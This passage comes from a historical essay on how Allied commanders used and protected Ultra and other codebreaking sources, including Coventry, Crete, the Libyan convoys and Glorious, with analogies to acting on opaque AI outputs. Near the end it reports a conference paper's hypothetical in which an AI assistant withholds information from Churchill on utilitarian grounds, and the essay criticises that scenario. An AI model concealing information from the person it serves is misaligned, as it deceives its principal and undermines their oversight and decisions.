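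The Germans therefore rejected Hall's cover story but still reached a conclusion that protected Room 40. A cover story can protect a source even if the enemy does not believe it, as long as the facts the enemy can check fit another harmless explanation. Hall could arrange those facts because he could read the message line by line and see that its date, heading and gaps would expose his source. Staff with an unexplained AI output have no such list of revealing details to work from.

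### Convoys to Libya

Rommel's army in North Africa depended on ships from Italy, and from July 1941 the British had advance notice of almost every convoy. Stille (1994), in *The Influence of British Operational Intelligence on the War at Sea*, a student paper at the US Naval War College, traces this partly to a German mistake. The Italian navy had changed its ciphers in October 1940, and the British could then read little of its traffic. The Germans nevertheless suspected that the Italian codes were insecure and persuaded the Italians to adopt a Swedish machine, the C38, which Bletchley Park quickly broke. According to Hinsley, the decrypts rose from 600 in July 1941 to 4,000 in July 1942.

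Under the British rule, an aircraft had to find a convoy, and be seen to find it, before anyone attacked. Stille describes this process for Force K, a small group of cruisers and destroyers based at Malta. Bletchley sent the decrypted sailing plan to the admiral commanding at Malta, who turned it into an ordinary operational order. An aircraft from Malta sighted the convoy, and Force K then sailed to intercept it. The British learned from further Italian signals what they had sunk.

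Hinsley reported in 1993 that the Axis command came to believe the British had some 400 submarines in the Mediterranean and a huge fleet of reconnaissance aircraft on Malta, when they actually had 25 submarines and at times only three aircraft. To stop their own crews from wondering why one flight always found the ships, the British sent two or three other flights to search elsewhere. German officers also suspected informers in the Italian navy, much as the 1917 investigator had suspected the embassy in Washington.

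This rule has a second advantage for the user of an opaque system, because the aircraft that hides the source also checks the system's output. Once a pilot has seen the convoy, the staff can order the attack on his report alone, having used the system only to decide where to look. A wrong output then wastes some flying hours but does not lead to a failed operation. The method works only for things that an aircraft might have found by itself, such as ships at sea, and cannot confirm intentions, such as what a submarine commander plans to do the next day.

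The sighting also warned the enemy. The Italians sent 43 ships to Africa between 18 November and 13 December 1941, of which 14 arrived, 16 were lost and 13 turned back, according to an essay published by the Naval History and Heritage Command. The ships that turned back did not deliver their cargo to Rommel, but the British would have to attack them again.

The losses varied greatly while the British went on reading the cipher. The figures below come from Stille, except those for August 1942 and the higher one for October 1942, which are Hinsley's.

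| Period | British position | Axis losses on the route to Africa |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 1940 | Italian ciphers mostly unreadable, few ships and aircraft at Malta | Under 2 percent of shipping |
| June to October 1941 | C38 readable from late June, aircraft and submarines at Malta | 16 percent of cargo |
| November 1941 | Force K added | 62 percent of cargo |
| February and March 1942 | C38 readable, Malta under heavy bombing | None in the large convoys that sailed |
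| Second half of August 1942 | Malta resupplied | 33 percent of cargo, 41 percent of fuel |
| October 1942 | Malta's attacks at full strength | 44 or 45 percent of cargo |

The British had been able to read the C38 for four months before losses jumped with the arrival of Force K. In early 1942 they could still read it but could do almost nothing with the information. The decrypts were worth much less without ships and aircraft to send. The value of a source in the models of the previous section therefore depends on the owner's forces, which can be lost suddenly, as well as on the enemy's suspicions.

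On 19 December 1941, Force K ran into an Italian minefield and ceased to be an effective force. Stille thinks this might not have happened if the British had passed on the Ultra intelligence they held about Italian minelaying, or had cleared the force's commander to receive it. Protecting Ultra may therefore have led to the loss of the force that made it most useful.

Historians disagree about how many sinkings to credit to Ultra. Hinsley held that the decrypts helped to sink about half of the ships supplying the Axis in North Africa. Stille found that British intelligence had tracked 46 of the 48 cargo ships lost on the route between June and October 1942. He also cites an Italian historian who, counting conservatively, attributed the loss of 86 merchant ships and nine warships directly to Ultra. Those 86 merchant ships are about 15 percent of the 565 that Italy lost between 1940 and 1943,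 though some of the 565 sank outside the Mediterranean.

These figures measure different things. British intelligence might track a ship that a submarine would have met anyway, but the Italian's count includes only ships lost because of Ultra. O'Hara and Cernuschi (2013), in *The Other Ultra*, re-examined the two months before the battle of Alam el Halfa, which ended on 2 September 1942. According to a blog post on their work, *New article on ULTRA in the Med* (2013), they found that Ultra was not always accurate or timely, and that Hinsley had credited it with sinkings that had nothing to do with signals intelligence. Hinsley's official history is still the fullest account, but he had worked at Bletchley, and smaller claims about Ultra's effect on this campaign are safer.

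The best-known breach of the reconnaissance rule was an attack on five supply ships that sailed from Naples when the Axis army in Africa badly needed their cargo. An aircraft could not have found them soon enough, so Churchill approved the attack based on Ultra alone, and the British sank all five. The Germans grew suspicious. The British reportedly tried to reassure them by radioing congratulations to an invented spy in Naples, and in some versions of the story the Germans decrypted the message and believed it.

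This story is poorly documented. It goes back at least to *The Ultra Secret* (1974) by F. W. Winterbotham, who had supervised the distribution of Ultra to commanders but wrote from memory, without access to the archives. The usual version gives neither a date nor the names of the ships. Stille describes two convoys as destroyed to the last ship, one of seven ships and one of two, though he does not list every convoy. The usual accounts offer neither a file copy of the message nor a German decrypt of it, either of which would settle the matter. The story is plausible because the British did attribute Ultra to invented agents for a time, though Hinsley wrote in the London Review of Books, in a review of *Ultra and Mediterranean Strategy 1941-1945*, that the Admiralty never did so. It should count as a veteran's recollection, not as an established case.

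### Yamamoto

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto commanded Japan's Combined Fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. On 14 April 1943, American codebreakers read a message in JN-25, the Japanese navy's main code, that gave the timetable for his visit to Balalae, a small island off Bougainville in the Solomons. He would be within reach of American fighters for a short time on the morning of 18 April.

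Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, had to decide whether killing Yamamoto was worth the risk of revealing that the Americans were reading a Japanese code. Reading that code had helped him win at Midway ten months earlier. He asked his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, whether Japan had anyone better to replace Yamamoto. Layton thought not, and Nimitz approved the attack. No written order from President Roosevelt has been found, though popular accounts say he ordered it.

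Sixteen P-38 fighters from Guadalcanal flew a long, low course over open water and met Yamamoto's aircraft almost exactly on time. They shot down his bomber and killed him.

Shooting down Yamamoto's aircraft was much harder to explain away than sinking a convoy. Aircraft from Malta searched for ships every day, so a sighting there needed no explanation, but American fighters did not ordinarily patrol the coast of Bougainville, at the limit of their range. The Americans sent no scout ahead because Yamamoto would have turned back if the Japanese had seen it. Afterwards, they spread the story that coastwatchers, Allied observers hidden on the islands, had seen him board his aircraft.

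A cover story like this works only if many people keep to it, and not everyone did. On the way home one of the pilots, Thomas Lanphier, boasted over an open radio channel in words that pointed to Yamamoto. Talk spread on Guadalcanal, and an Associated Press correspondent wrote an account that the censors had to stop. The Japanese navy still kept using JN-25, and the Americans went on reading it.

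The British are usually said to have been dismayed that the Americans would risk such a source to kill one admiral. That fits the British rule that a momentary advantage never justified a risk to the source, and the two countries did quarrel over security. The War Department accepted the British rules for Ultra two months after Yamamoto's death, but the Navy had decided on the attack, and the timing does not prove a connection.

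Historians know who authorised the attack and when, but not how much harm Nimitz expected from exposing the source, or whether he tried to estimate it. He seems to have mainly considered the attack's benefit. Even that is hard to judge, because the Japanese appointed another commander within weeks.

### The German inquiries into Enigma

At the beginning of June 1941, Bletchley Park began to read the German navy's Enigma messages nearly as fast as the Germans sent them. The Royal Navy immediately used the decrypts to hunt German supply ships stationed in the Atlantic. The Admiralty worried that catching them all would look suspicious, so it decided to leave two, the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, alone. British warships whose crews did not know about this plan came across both by chance, and the Germans lost them too.

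The U-boats soon began meeting enemies where they expected none. In September 1941 three of them arranged to meet in a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands, and a British submarine arrived to attack them. (Some retellings wrongly place the episode in the Caribbean and describe the submarine as a destroyer.) Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, did not believe this was a coincidence and asked for a review of Enigma's security. The navy's signals experts replied that if there was a leak, it did not come from the machine.

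German cryptanalysts knew that an attack on Enigma was possible in principle, but thought it would need an impractical amount of labour and equipment. They estimated what the enemy could do based on their own resources, and had not imagined a codebreaking centre with thousands of staff and its own machines.

The Germans also took comfort from the work of the B-Dienst, their navy's codebreaking service, which was reading some of the Royal Navy's traffic, including convoy codes early in the war. If the British had been reading Enigma, their messages should have contained signs of it. But the Admiralty sent Ultra to ships at sea under one-time pads, which use each key only once and cannot be broken if the users follow the rules. Ultra therefore did not appear in the messages the B-Dienst could read.

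Every suspicious encounter had another possible explanation. Anyone listening could take a bearing on a U-boat that used its radio, and there might be spies working in the French dockyards. From the spring of 1943, a new centimetre-wave radar could also pick out a conning tower on a dark night. Günter Hessler, a former U-boat commander whom the Admiralty commissioned in 1947 to write a history from the German naval archives, described several detailed wartime investigations, all of which cleared Enigma. He attributed the U-boats' defeat mainly to Allied radar.

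He was partly right, which made the explanation hard to dislodge. Radar did help sink U-boats, and no investigator could have separated the boats it found unaided from those whose patrol areas the Allies already knew. Hall had needed to forge a trail to Mexico, but here the Allies had a true explanation for many of the facts. A staff with several good sources can attribute what it learns from the others to the least secret one, but a staff whose only good source is an AI system cannot.

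Restraint also weakened as the war went on. Before the summer of 1943 the Allies had mostly used the decrypts to steer convoys away from U-boats, and the Germans could explain a missed convoy in many ways. In the Atlantic the Allies generally held back from attacking a boat that only the decrypts had located until a search aircraft could appear to have found it. Then, as Hinsley relates, they extended their offensive to the points where U-boats refuelled. These were in open ocean, where nothing else would have drawn a patrol, and the Americans attacked there more freely than the British liked. The Germans blamed radar for the attacks and kept using Enigma.

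#### The change of February 1942

The German navy believed Enigma was secure when it introduced a four-wheel version, which kept Bletchley from reading the Atlantic U-boats' messages from February to December 1942. The change did not result from an inquiry. Dönitz's unease may have hastened it, but his experts had told him a few months earlier that the existing machine was safe.

Axelrod and Iliev's model counts a loss of this sort under persistence, the chance that an unused source survives, and a loss caused by suspicion under stealth. The German records are not enough to divide the February change neatly between the two. If the unease after the Cape Verde meeting contributed to the change, British use of the source helped cause its loss, even though the inquiry had found nothing.

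Hinsley gives figures for what the British had gained before the change. In the four months to the end of June 1941, the U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month. From July to December they averaged 120,000 tons a month, and in November they sank only 62,000. He cites a calculation that steering convoys around the U-boats saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships, after allowing for the larger number of boats at sea.

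Bletchley's loss of access to U-boat traffic was slow to affect the convoys because the U-boats spent much of 1942 off the American coast. Losses on the convoy routes rose only when the U-boats returned in the autumn. After Bletchley broke the new key in December, sinkings fell markedly until the end of February 1943, although the number of U-boats on patrol kept growing. In March sinkings rose sharply again, even though Bletchley was reading the traffic, because there were now too many U-boats for convoys to go around.

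This sequence is the closest the records come to an experiment, because the source was present, then absent, then present again. It supports Hinsley's claim that Ultra alone made the diversions succeed. It is weaker evidence of how the war would have gone without Ultra, because the number of U-boats, their hunting grounds and the Allied escorts all changed at the same time.

### Rules, outcomes and near misses

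The archives document intentions well. They contain the rules for handling Ultra, the orders that commanders issued after receiving it, and, on the German side, the reasoning of the men who looked for the leak. Hinsley thought historians could establish what information Ultra gave, when it arrived, and what its recipients did next. Estimates of how far it shortened the war are speculative, as he warned.

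Jeffrey Richelson thought Ultra might have shortened the war by about three months, rather than Hinsley's two years or more. He reasoned that by the summer of 1945 the United States had an atomic bomb it could have dropped on Hamburg or Berlin, which would have ended the war anyway. He allowed that Ultra might have shortened the war by as much as two years if the bomb had failed. Both men accept the same record of decrypts and sinkings, and their estimates differ almost entirely because they make different assumptions about what would have happened without Ultra.

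The risk of losing the source is just as hard to estimate from the record, because the British may have been very safe or may have been lucky several times. If the Germans held four serious inquiries into Enigma, and each had a one in five chance of condemning the machine, all four would still have cleared it about 41% of the time. With an even chance each time, all four would have cleared it one time in sixteen, which is unlikely but plausible. The real inquiries were not independent, since each could rely on the one before, so the record is even weaker evidence of the risk than this arithmetic suggests.

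The famous cases are also a biased sample, because people tell stories about sources that survived. In the 1920s, Stanley Baldwin's government publicly disclosed information from decrypted Soviet messages. The Soviets changed their ciphers, and the British could no longer read their messages. The cause of that loss is clear because the government used no cover story. If an enemy quietly changed its ciphers after one odd incident, the cause would be harder to identify, because the codebreakers would see only that the messages had become unreadable.

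## Coventry and Crete, where secrecy is said to have prevented action

People who say that lives were given up to protect Ultra usually cite the German raid on Coventry in November 1940 or the loss of Crete in May 1941. When the owner of a source decides not to use it, the archives show a warning that nobody acted on. They show the same thing when a staff disbelieved the warning or lacked the means to respond. Anyone who claims that secrecy prevented an action therefore has to rule out those two explanations.

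### Winterbotham's claim about Coventry

On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers attacked Coventry, an industrial city of about 238,000 people in the English Midlands, for some ten hours. They destroyed more than 4,300 homes and killed between 500 and 570 people.

Winterbotham gave his version in *The Ultra Secret*, the memoir that also describes the invented spy in Naples. According to *Winston Churchill and the Bombing of Coventry*, an article that disputes his story, he wrote that a decrypt that spelled out the city's name arrived at 3 p.m. on the day of the raid, and that he immediately telephoned it to one of Churchill's private secretaries. In his account, Churchill then decided against special measures because they might show the Germans that Britain was reading Enigma. The decrypts were still closed to the public when the book appeared in 1974, so few readers could challenge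 him.

### The days before the raid

The first hint came from a captured German airman. An Air Staff note of 11 November, reproduced in the National Archives' *"Moonlight Sonata" and Operation "Cold Water" October-November 1940*, records that he had told his room-mate about a colossal raid on Coventry and Birmingham, planned for the full moon between 15 and 20 November. Word of a huge operation code-named Moonlight Sonata came the same day from "another source", which was Enigma.

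The decrypted signal listed code words for the aircraft taking part, and the figure 9 stood for a target called Korn. Analysts had worked out that Loge meant London and Paula meant Paris, but not what Korn meant. Historians now take it to mean Coventry, though this is not quite certain, because German aircrew reported fires at "Korn" while bombing Southampton two weeks later. Ghost Bombers, a website on the German pathfinder unit, suggests that the word may have meant only the target area.

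Early on 12 November another decrypt reached R. V. Jones, the scientist who led the British effort against the radio beams that guided German bombers. It pointed to a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham and gave beam settings for each, but no date. An article from the International Churchill Society (2009) explains that the decrypt did not mention Moonlight Sonata and nobody connected the two. Jones had not seen the prisoner's statement either. Different people therefore held two documents that named Coventry, and apparently nobody compared them.

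Air Intelligence expected an attack in the south. Its report to Churchill on 12 November listed five possible targets: central London, Greater London, the Thames Valley, the Kent coast and the Essex coast. Writing in the journal *Finest Hour*, Churchill's official biographer Martin Gilbert (2008) reported from the Air Ministry files that the senior air intelligence officer at Bletchley had written of "pretty definite information" that the attack would fall on London and the counties around it. The analysts at Bletchley doubted the prisoner's story because it was older than their own evidence.

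The files contain no new decrypts between 1.15 a.m. on 13 November and 2.40 a.m. on 15 November, by which time the bombing was well under way.

At 3 a.m. on 14 November, the Air Staff issued orders for its counter-plan, Cold Water. Churchill read a summary of the situation just after midday, when he came back from Neville Chamberlain's funeral. The summary gave the target area as "probably in the vicinity of London". The staff hoped to get instructions out in time if new information pointed to Coventry, Birmingham or elsewhere.

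During the afternoon, British listeners found that the German beams crossed over Coventry. Gilbert gives no hour, but other histories put it at about three o'clock. Churchill meanwhile set off by car to spend the weekend near Oxford. On the way he opened a locked box from Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, and told the driver to turn back, because he would not spend a quiet night in the country while London was under heavy attack. That evening he sent the Downing Street typists home, ordered two secretaries to a deep shelter, and went up to the Air Ministry roof to wait for the bombers. At 7.20 p.m. the first German aircraft dropped marker flares on Coventry.

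### What the defenders tried

Cold Water had six parts. The RAF would listen for German radio activity and jam the beams. Its bombers would patrol over the airfields of the two German air fleets and attack the bases of the pathfinder unit. They would also bomb the beam transmitters near Cherbourg by flying up the beams and releasing their bombs in the silent zone above the masts. Other bombers would raid a German city. At home, night fighters and anti-aircraft guns would concentrate against the raiders. Gilbert describes the plan as rushing fire engines to the threatened city, but the Air Staff's note does not mention this, so he may have confused it with civil defence orders.

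When the beams showed the target, the Air Ministry sent eight bombers against the airfields and kept a fighter patrol over Coventry. About a hundred British fighters flew that night. The city already had more guns than usual, because Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour, had complained about its weak defences and Churchill had ordered reinforcements a week earlier. Coventry had five times as many anti-aircraft guns per person as London.

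Almost none of the British defences against the Coventry raid worked. The guns fired more than 6,700 rounds and brought down one bomber. The early bombs cut the telephone lines between the batteries, and the noise made the sound-locators useless. The jamming failed because the German aircraft carried a new receiver that filtered out all but one tone, and the British transmitters were sending a different one. High explosive broke the water mains, so the firemen ran short of water as the incendiaries fell. *Ghost Bombers* attributes the wider failure to the state of night defence in late 1940, when radar-directed guns and radar-equipped fighters were not yet good enough to do much harm.

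Historic Coventry, a local history site, points out that the British could find the beams with their own receivers, so jamming them would not have exposed Ultra. The beams also gave the RAF a cover story for everything it did over the city. E in the inequality was therefore close to zero for every measure in the plan aimed at the beams, and the defenders had no reason to hold back.

### The verdict on the claim

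Winterbotham's story depends on one message, and nobody has found it. Jones, who received copies of the decrypts at the same time as Winterbotham, said it never existed. He recalled travelling home that evening and wondering where the raid would be. *Ghost Bombers* reports that the signals in the archives do not contradict Jones in any significant detail. John Colville, one of Churchill's secretaries, wrote in his diary that night that the Air Ministry was having difficulty determining the destination. The story of the car turning back is weaker evidence, since it comes from another secretary's 1976 letter to *The Times*.

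Some of Winterbotham's critics overstated their case. Peter Calvocoressi, who headed the air section at Bletchley, wrote that Ultra never mentioned Coventry, which the decrypt of 12 November disproves. Hinsley thought the codebreakers knew that the target would be Coventry or Birmingham. Ralph Bennett, a Bletchley veteran and historian of Ultra, thought the decrypts had pointed to the Midlands but that Churchill learned of Coventry too late to do anything more. Both views are hard to reconcile with an Air Ministry summary that still favoured London as the target on the day of the raid. Hinsley and Bennett differ over how well the analysts understood the decrypts, but neither supports the charge that Churchill let the raid proceed.

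What Churchill read in the car is also uncertain. Ghost Bombers notes that a file about his daily supply of decrypts is missing from the archives and that the surviving daily briefings begin in March 1941. If the beams pointed to Coventry by three o'clock, the Air Ministry should have been able to tell him before he climbed to the roof, and no one has explained why he still expected the bombers over London. Perhaps the report stayed with the officers who had to act on it. Winterbotham, writing from memory 34 years later, may have mistaken a real report about the beams for a decrypt that arrived at the same hour, but this is also unproven.

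If the Coventry story were true, it would show that a prime minister once valued a source above several hundred lives and a city's factories, but not that he was right, since nobody could calculate what the Germans would have done if the city had been evacuated that afternoon. Even a staff with no secret to protect might have decided against evacuating. For example, if it gave Coventry a one in ten chance of being that night's target, and a needless evacuation would do a quarter as much harm as a timely one would do good, the expected gain from evacuating would be 0.1B − 0.9 × 0.25B, or −0.125B, where B is the benefit of a timely evacuation. That is before counting any harm from exposing the source.

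### What Ultra told Freyberg

Major-General Bernard Freyberg, a New Zealander, took command on Crete on 30 April 1941. He had about 42,000 Allied troops, many of them just evacuated from Greece. The Germans invaded from the air on 20 May, and the last evacuation ships left on the night of 31 May. The battle was decided at Maleme, an airfield near the western end of the island. During the first night, the New Zealand battalion on Hill 107, which overlooked the runway, withdrew because it mistakenly believed it had lost two companies. German transport aircraft began landing reinforcements at the airfield the next day, and soon about twenty aircraft were landing every hour.

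Denis Lenihan's *The Battle of Crete 1941* (2015–16) compares the messages sent to Crete with the decrypts behind them and with the course of the battle. Its central document is a decrypt that Bletchley sent out on 6 May, describing a plan for paratroops to seize Maleme, Heraklion and Retimo. Aircraft would move in, and troops landed from transports would follow, with more men and supplies coming by sea. A long summary went directly to Freyberg on 13 May.

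| | Summary of 13 May | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Preparations complete on 17 May, no date for the attack | Attack on 20 May |
| Places | Maleme, Heraklion and Retimo | The same three, and the area around Canea |
| Whole force | 30,000 to 35,000 men | About 22,000 |
| By parachute | About 12,000 | 8,060 or 9,530 with those in gliders, depending on the account |
| By sea | 10,000 | Two battalions set out in small boats, and the Royal Navy stopped both |
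| Transport aircraft | About 600 | 520 |

The summary was right about the places but too high on every number. Lenihan thinks much of the detail was educated guesswork, which the compilers did not separate from what they had read in German signals. Freyberg could not tell which figures came from an enemy order and which from a British officer's estimate. In that respect he was like the naval staff with its convoy warning. He also did not receive several messages about Crete, including two that mentioned gliders, because they went only to Cairo.

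### The disputed order

Freyberg's son Paul defended his father in *The truth about Crete*, a 1991 letter to The Spectator replying to a review of Antony Beevor's history of the battle. He wrote that General Wavell, the commander-in-chief in the Middle East, told Freyberg about Ultra near Canea on 30 April and forbade him to act on it without another source. A staff officer, Brigadier Dorman-Smith, brought updated intelligence on 11 May. Freyberg sent him back with a warning that Crete could not be held unless the rule changed, because most of the troops were along the beaches and too few near the airfields. On 13 May, according to Paul Freyberg, Wavell repeated the ban and added that the authorities in England would rather lose Crete than risk Ultra.

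Paul Freyberg said he had Wavell's letter of 8 May, which showed that Wavell had briefed his father and told him to keep the source to himself. That order did not restrict troop movements. He did not say that he had the letter of 13 May. The account of the ban otherwise rests on what his father told him shortly before dying in 1963, more than twenty years after the battle, when his father had a reputation to defend.

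Some evidence supports him. Hinsley wrote to Paul Freyberg that he had a "feeling" that the rules had been even stricter in the spring of 1941 than later, when reconnaissance aircraft and prisoners could more often provide cover. At General Freyberg's prompting, the court of inquiry after the battle mentioned another plan for Maleme that nobody had carried out. Brigadier Puttick, who commanded the New Zealand Division, wanted to bring Greek troops from Kastelli, fifteen miles away, to cover the open ground west of the airfield. General Freyberg refused, and Geoffrey Cox, who served on his staff in Crete, inferred that he did so out of concern for the source.

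New Zealand's official historian, D. M. Davin, explained that refusal without referring to intelligence. By the time the Greek authorities agreed to the move, on 13 May, Freyberg and Puttick thought it was too late, since the men lacked transport and would have had to dig in again. According to the latest intelligence, the Germans would be ready on 17 May. Davin may not have been free to mention Ultra in 1953, so his silence about it proves little, but transport really was short on Crete.

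Bennett raised a more general objection. General Wilson, who commanded the Allied forces in Greece that spring, used Ultra without cover, and Bennett found no evidence that anyone had forbidden it. On 16 May Freyberg himself circulated an intelligence report to his battalions that Bennett thought read "alarmingly like a close paraphrase" of the summary. If the Germans had captured a copy, they would have learned far more from it than from seeing a few extra companies beside a runway. The navy also took risks in May and June when, at Hinsley's suggestion, British warships captured two German weather trawlers to get their Enigma papers, with no reconnaissance aircraft to explain how they had found them.

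Bennett still accepted much of Paul Freyberg's account, including the conversation in the garden. Lenihan also finds the ban credible, but he shows that Paul misdated the summary by about a week. It went out on 13 May, so General Freyberg's request of 12 May cannot have been based on it, though it could have been based on the decrypt of 6 May. The ban is plausible but unproven, and if a strict rule existed, commanders elsewhere were not following it.

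### The threat from the sea

Beevor argued that Freyberg misunderstood what he read. On this view, Freyberg expected a major landing from the sea, kept too many men on the coast, and on 21 May misread a signal that might have saved the island. Bletchley had reported that the Germans planned an air landing and an attack on Canea, as well as a landing from small ships if sea conditions allowed. Beevor argued that Freyberg combined these into a seaborne assault on Canea and delayed the counter-attack on Maleme while he waited for it.

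Cox thought Beevor was probably right about the misreading but denied that it mattered, because the signal gave Freyberg no reason to change the plan for Maleme. Ian McGibbon, in NZHistory's *The Controversies*, calls the signal too simple an explanation for the failure. The counter-attack had only two battalions, and the Germans at the airfield had received fresh troops, so an earlier start might not have helped. He gives more attention to the local commanders. The battalion commander left Hill 107, his brigadier approved this from a distant headquarters, and two neighbouring battalions did not carry out orders to counter-attack at once if the Germans reached the airfield.

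Freyberg's fear of a seaborne landing was also more reasonable than it looks. According to the summary of 13 May, 10,000 men would come by ship. Churchill and the Admiralty were still pressing the navy to stop a landing as late as 25 May, and Bennett defended Freyberg on this point. The intelligence that Dorman-Smith brought on 11 May indicated that no ships would arrive until the third day of the battle or later, and Paul Freyberg thought his father should have been free to act on it by moving men from the beaches. The Germans had planned to send the first flotilla in on the evening of the first day and the second on the following day, but delays, head winds and the Royal Navy kept them from landing. If they had arrived in daylight under German air cover, a commander who had moved his men off the beaches because of Ultra would have left the beaches poorly defended on the basis of a wrong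 forecast.

Moving the Greeks from Kastelli would also have had a drawback. On the first day, 72 German paratroops landed near the town, and the Greeks, under New Zealand instructors, killed or captured all of them.

Hinsley changed his mind about Crete. In a 1993 talk at Cambridge, he recalled that Bletchley had felt strongly that Freyberg's command had misused its intelligence, and said that Bletchley had possibly been wrong. Bennett, who had praised the completeness of the forecast in 1989, wrote in 1996 that Ultra was never more than a random selection of the enemy's messages.

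If Wavell did forbid the move, Crete would be a better example of source protection than Coventry. People who understood Ultra's value would have overruled the commander who understood the airfield's, using a fixed rule that let no one weigh the two. The rule would also have suited the case badly. In November 1940, six months before the attack, the British commander on Crete had already predicted from the map that the Germans would land at Maleme, Retimo or Heraklion. More men at Maleme would have looked to the Germans like an ordinary precaution, so moving them there would have carried little risk of exposing Ultra. During the battle the Germans intercepted a message to Freyberg that was based on Ultra, and they still went on using Enigma. But even if Wavell did forbid the move, that would not prove that secrecy lost the island, because the hill above the airfield was lost when its defenders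 withdrew.

### Coventry as an example for machines

People still repeat the Coventry story despite the evidence against it. A writer in The Week's *History detective*, who concludes that it is false, reports hearing it from people at the top of the intelligence establishment. It also appears in writing about artificial intelligence. One conference paper on whether machines should be allowed to hide information describes a scenario in which Churchill has a smartphone with an intelligent assistant. The assistant knows about the raid and that his mother is visiting Coventry. It keeps her visit from him because it expects that he would save the town out of emotion and so reduce the chance of winning the war. The paper concludes that hiding information can be ethically right on utilitarian grounds, and that it makes little difference whether a person or a machine hides it.

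The paper concedes that the story may be untrue but treats this as irrelevant. That is reasonable for its narrow purpose, since one imaginable case is enough to show that concealment could sometimes do more good than harm. But the example is persuasive because it assumes that the target was known, that Churchill could only rescue the town or stay silent, that rescue would have exposed the source, and that silence was the correct decision. The real case contradicts these assumptions. In November 1940 the staff favoured the wrong city as the likely target, and the RAF openly defended the right one once the beams gave it a reason to.

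An assistant in the Air Ministry's position could not have known that saving Coventry would lose the war. It would have had a few conflicting reports and a guess about London. If it had withheld something from Churchill on that basis, the first question would be how often its forecasts came true, but the example assumes that the forecast is certain. Designers who treat Coventry as a precedent are likely to think more about when a machine may conceal what it knows than about whether it knows it. An agency that cited Coventry to justify withholding a machine's warning would be relying on a decision that, as far as the records show, nobody made. Force K, the cruiser squadron that ran into a minefield while its commander had no clearance for Ultra, is a less dramatic but better supported example.

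## Warnings passed on without their source or reasons

Unlike the commander of Force K, some officers early in the war received intelligence, but with either a false account of its source or no account they could follow. Much like the naval staff with its convoy warning, they had to judge a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

### An agent called Boniface

In 1940 the British Secret Intelligence Service hid the breaking of Enigma by attributing reports based on decrypts to an invented master spy, code-named Boniface, with a network of agents across Germany. A German who captured such a report would look for a traitor, as the investigator of 1917 had done, and not suspect that the cipher had been broken.

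Brigadier John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, later described to the Americans how recipients treated these reports. His account appears in *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a postwar review for USCIB, the board that oversaw American codebreaking. Officers who knew the secret used the reports properly. Some who had not been told guessed the truth and occasionally used the reports carelessly, and Bletchley had no control over them. The rest believed the cover story and threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels".

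Discarding the reports was reasonable for anyone who believed they came from spies. Suppose an officer thinks that spies are right one time in four. With the benefit of 100 and the loss of 50 from the convoy example, acting on a spy's report is worth 25 − 37.5 = −12.5, so he should ignore it even if exposure would do no harm. If the decrypt behind the report is right 95 times in 100, acting is worth 92.5. The disguise hid the source's reliability as well as its identity. It also misled officers about what they had to protect, because they would expect a careless action to lose one spy, not a cipher that the Allies were reading on every front.

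Tiltman gave no figures, and his recollection alone cannot show how many good reports officers discarded. He said that the British had dropped the disguise by the end of 1943, apparently for political reasons and not because it had failed as cover. Some commanders, including Freyberg by his son's account, had learned the truth well before then. The name Boniface remained in use after the British dropped the disguise. A file of The National Archives' *BONIFACE reports*, from the series passed to the prime minister, dates from 29 April 1945.

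### HMS *Glorious*

In June 1940 Harry Hinsley was 21 and had worked at Bletchley for eight months. Bletchley could not yet read the German navy's Enigma, so he studied patterns such as how many messages were sent, on which frequencies, and between which stations. This method, called traffic analysis, can show that a fleet is preparing for something without showing what.

Hinsley concluded that German heavy ships were about to leave the Baltic, and he warned the Admiralty, which did nothing. Bletchley Park's *Sir Francis Harry Hinsley* dates the warning to 7 June. According to HistoryNet, the battle cruisers *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* had sailed on 4 June. Either Hinsley had also warned the Admiralty earlier, or he was right about the ships but warned of their departure three days late.

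The British were then evacuating Norway. The aircraft carrier *Glorious*, carrying RAF fighters from Norway, left the main force at 3 a.m. on 8 June with two destroyers, *Ardent* and *Acasta*. The German ships sighted her that afternoon and opened fire at about 4:30. An early hit wrecked her flight deck, and she sank at 6:10. Both destroyers also sank. Spartacus Educational's *Francis Harry Hinsley* gives a total of 1,519 dead: 1,207 from *Glorious*, 160 from *Acasta* and 152 from *Ardent*. The Admiralty learned of the loss about a day later, from a German broadcast.

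The officers who received Hinsley's warnings had little reason to trust them. He was a civilian who had left university before finishing his degree, he had no German message to show them, and they did not understand his method well enough to judge it. One earlier success might have counted in his section's favour. According to the Friends of the Intelligence Corps Museum's *SIGINT successes and failures*, Bletchley had reported exceptionally heavy German traffic two months earlier, and the Admiralty had not recognised it as a sign that Germany was about to invade Norway. If anyone at the Admiralty had kept a record of the section's successes, the June warning would have seemed more credible. The museum also blames the April mistake for the loss of *Glorious*, but too much happened in the next two months for it to be more than a distant cause.

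A warning might not have saved the ship. *Glorious* was steaming at 17 knots with 12 of her 18 boilers lit, although she could make 30. HistoryNet reports that she had no aircraft in the air or ready to take off, and no lookout in the crow's nest, on a clear day in waters that the German navy could reach. Captain Guy D'Oyly-Hughes had fallen out with his air staff and had left his senior air officer ashore to face a court-martial. He had made the crossing several times without trouble. A captain who neglected these precautions might also have ignored a vague message that gave no position or time. Ben Barker, whose grandfather commanded *Ardent*, writes in *18 Aircraft, 18 Mines* that the navy's inquiry blamed D'Oyly-Hughes. Barker thinks the three ships sailed alone because of a secret plan to mine Swedish harbours, and that the Admiralty covered this up. The Admiralty has always said that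 *Glorious* was short of fuel. Others think the captain wanted to hurry home for the court-martial.

Even so, the Admiralty could have passed the warning on with almost no risk to its source. A carrier that flies patrols around itself gives no secret away, so E was close to zero. Suppose that saving the ships was worth 100 and that a needless alert would have wasted fuel and tired crews, a loss of 5. If a warning had one chance in four of changing the outcome, its benefit was 25, and sending it was justified if it was at least 5/30, or about 17 percent, reliable. The Admiralty could have doubted Hinsley a great deal and still had good reason to alert the fleet, or to keep *Glorious* with the other carrier.

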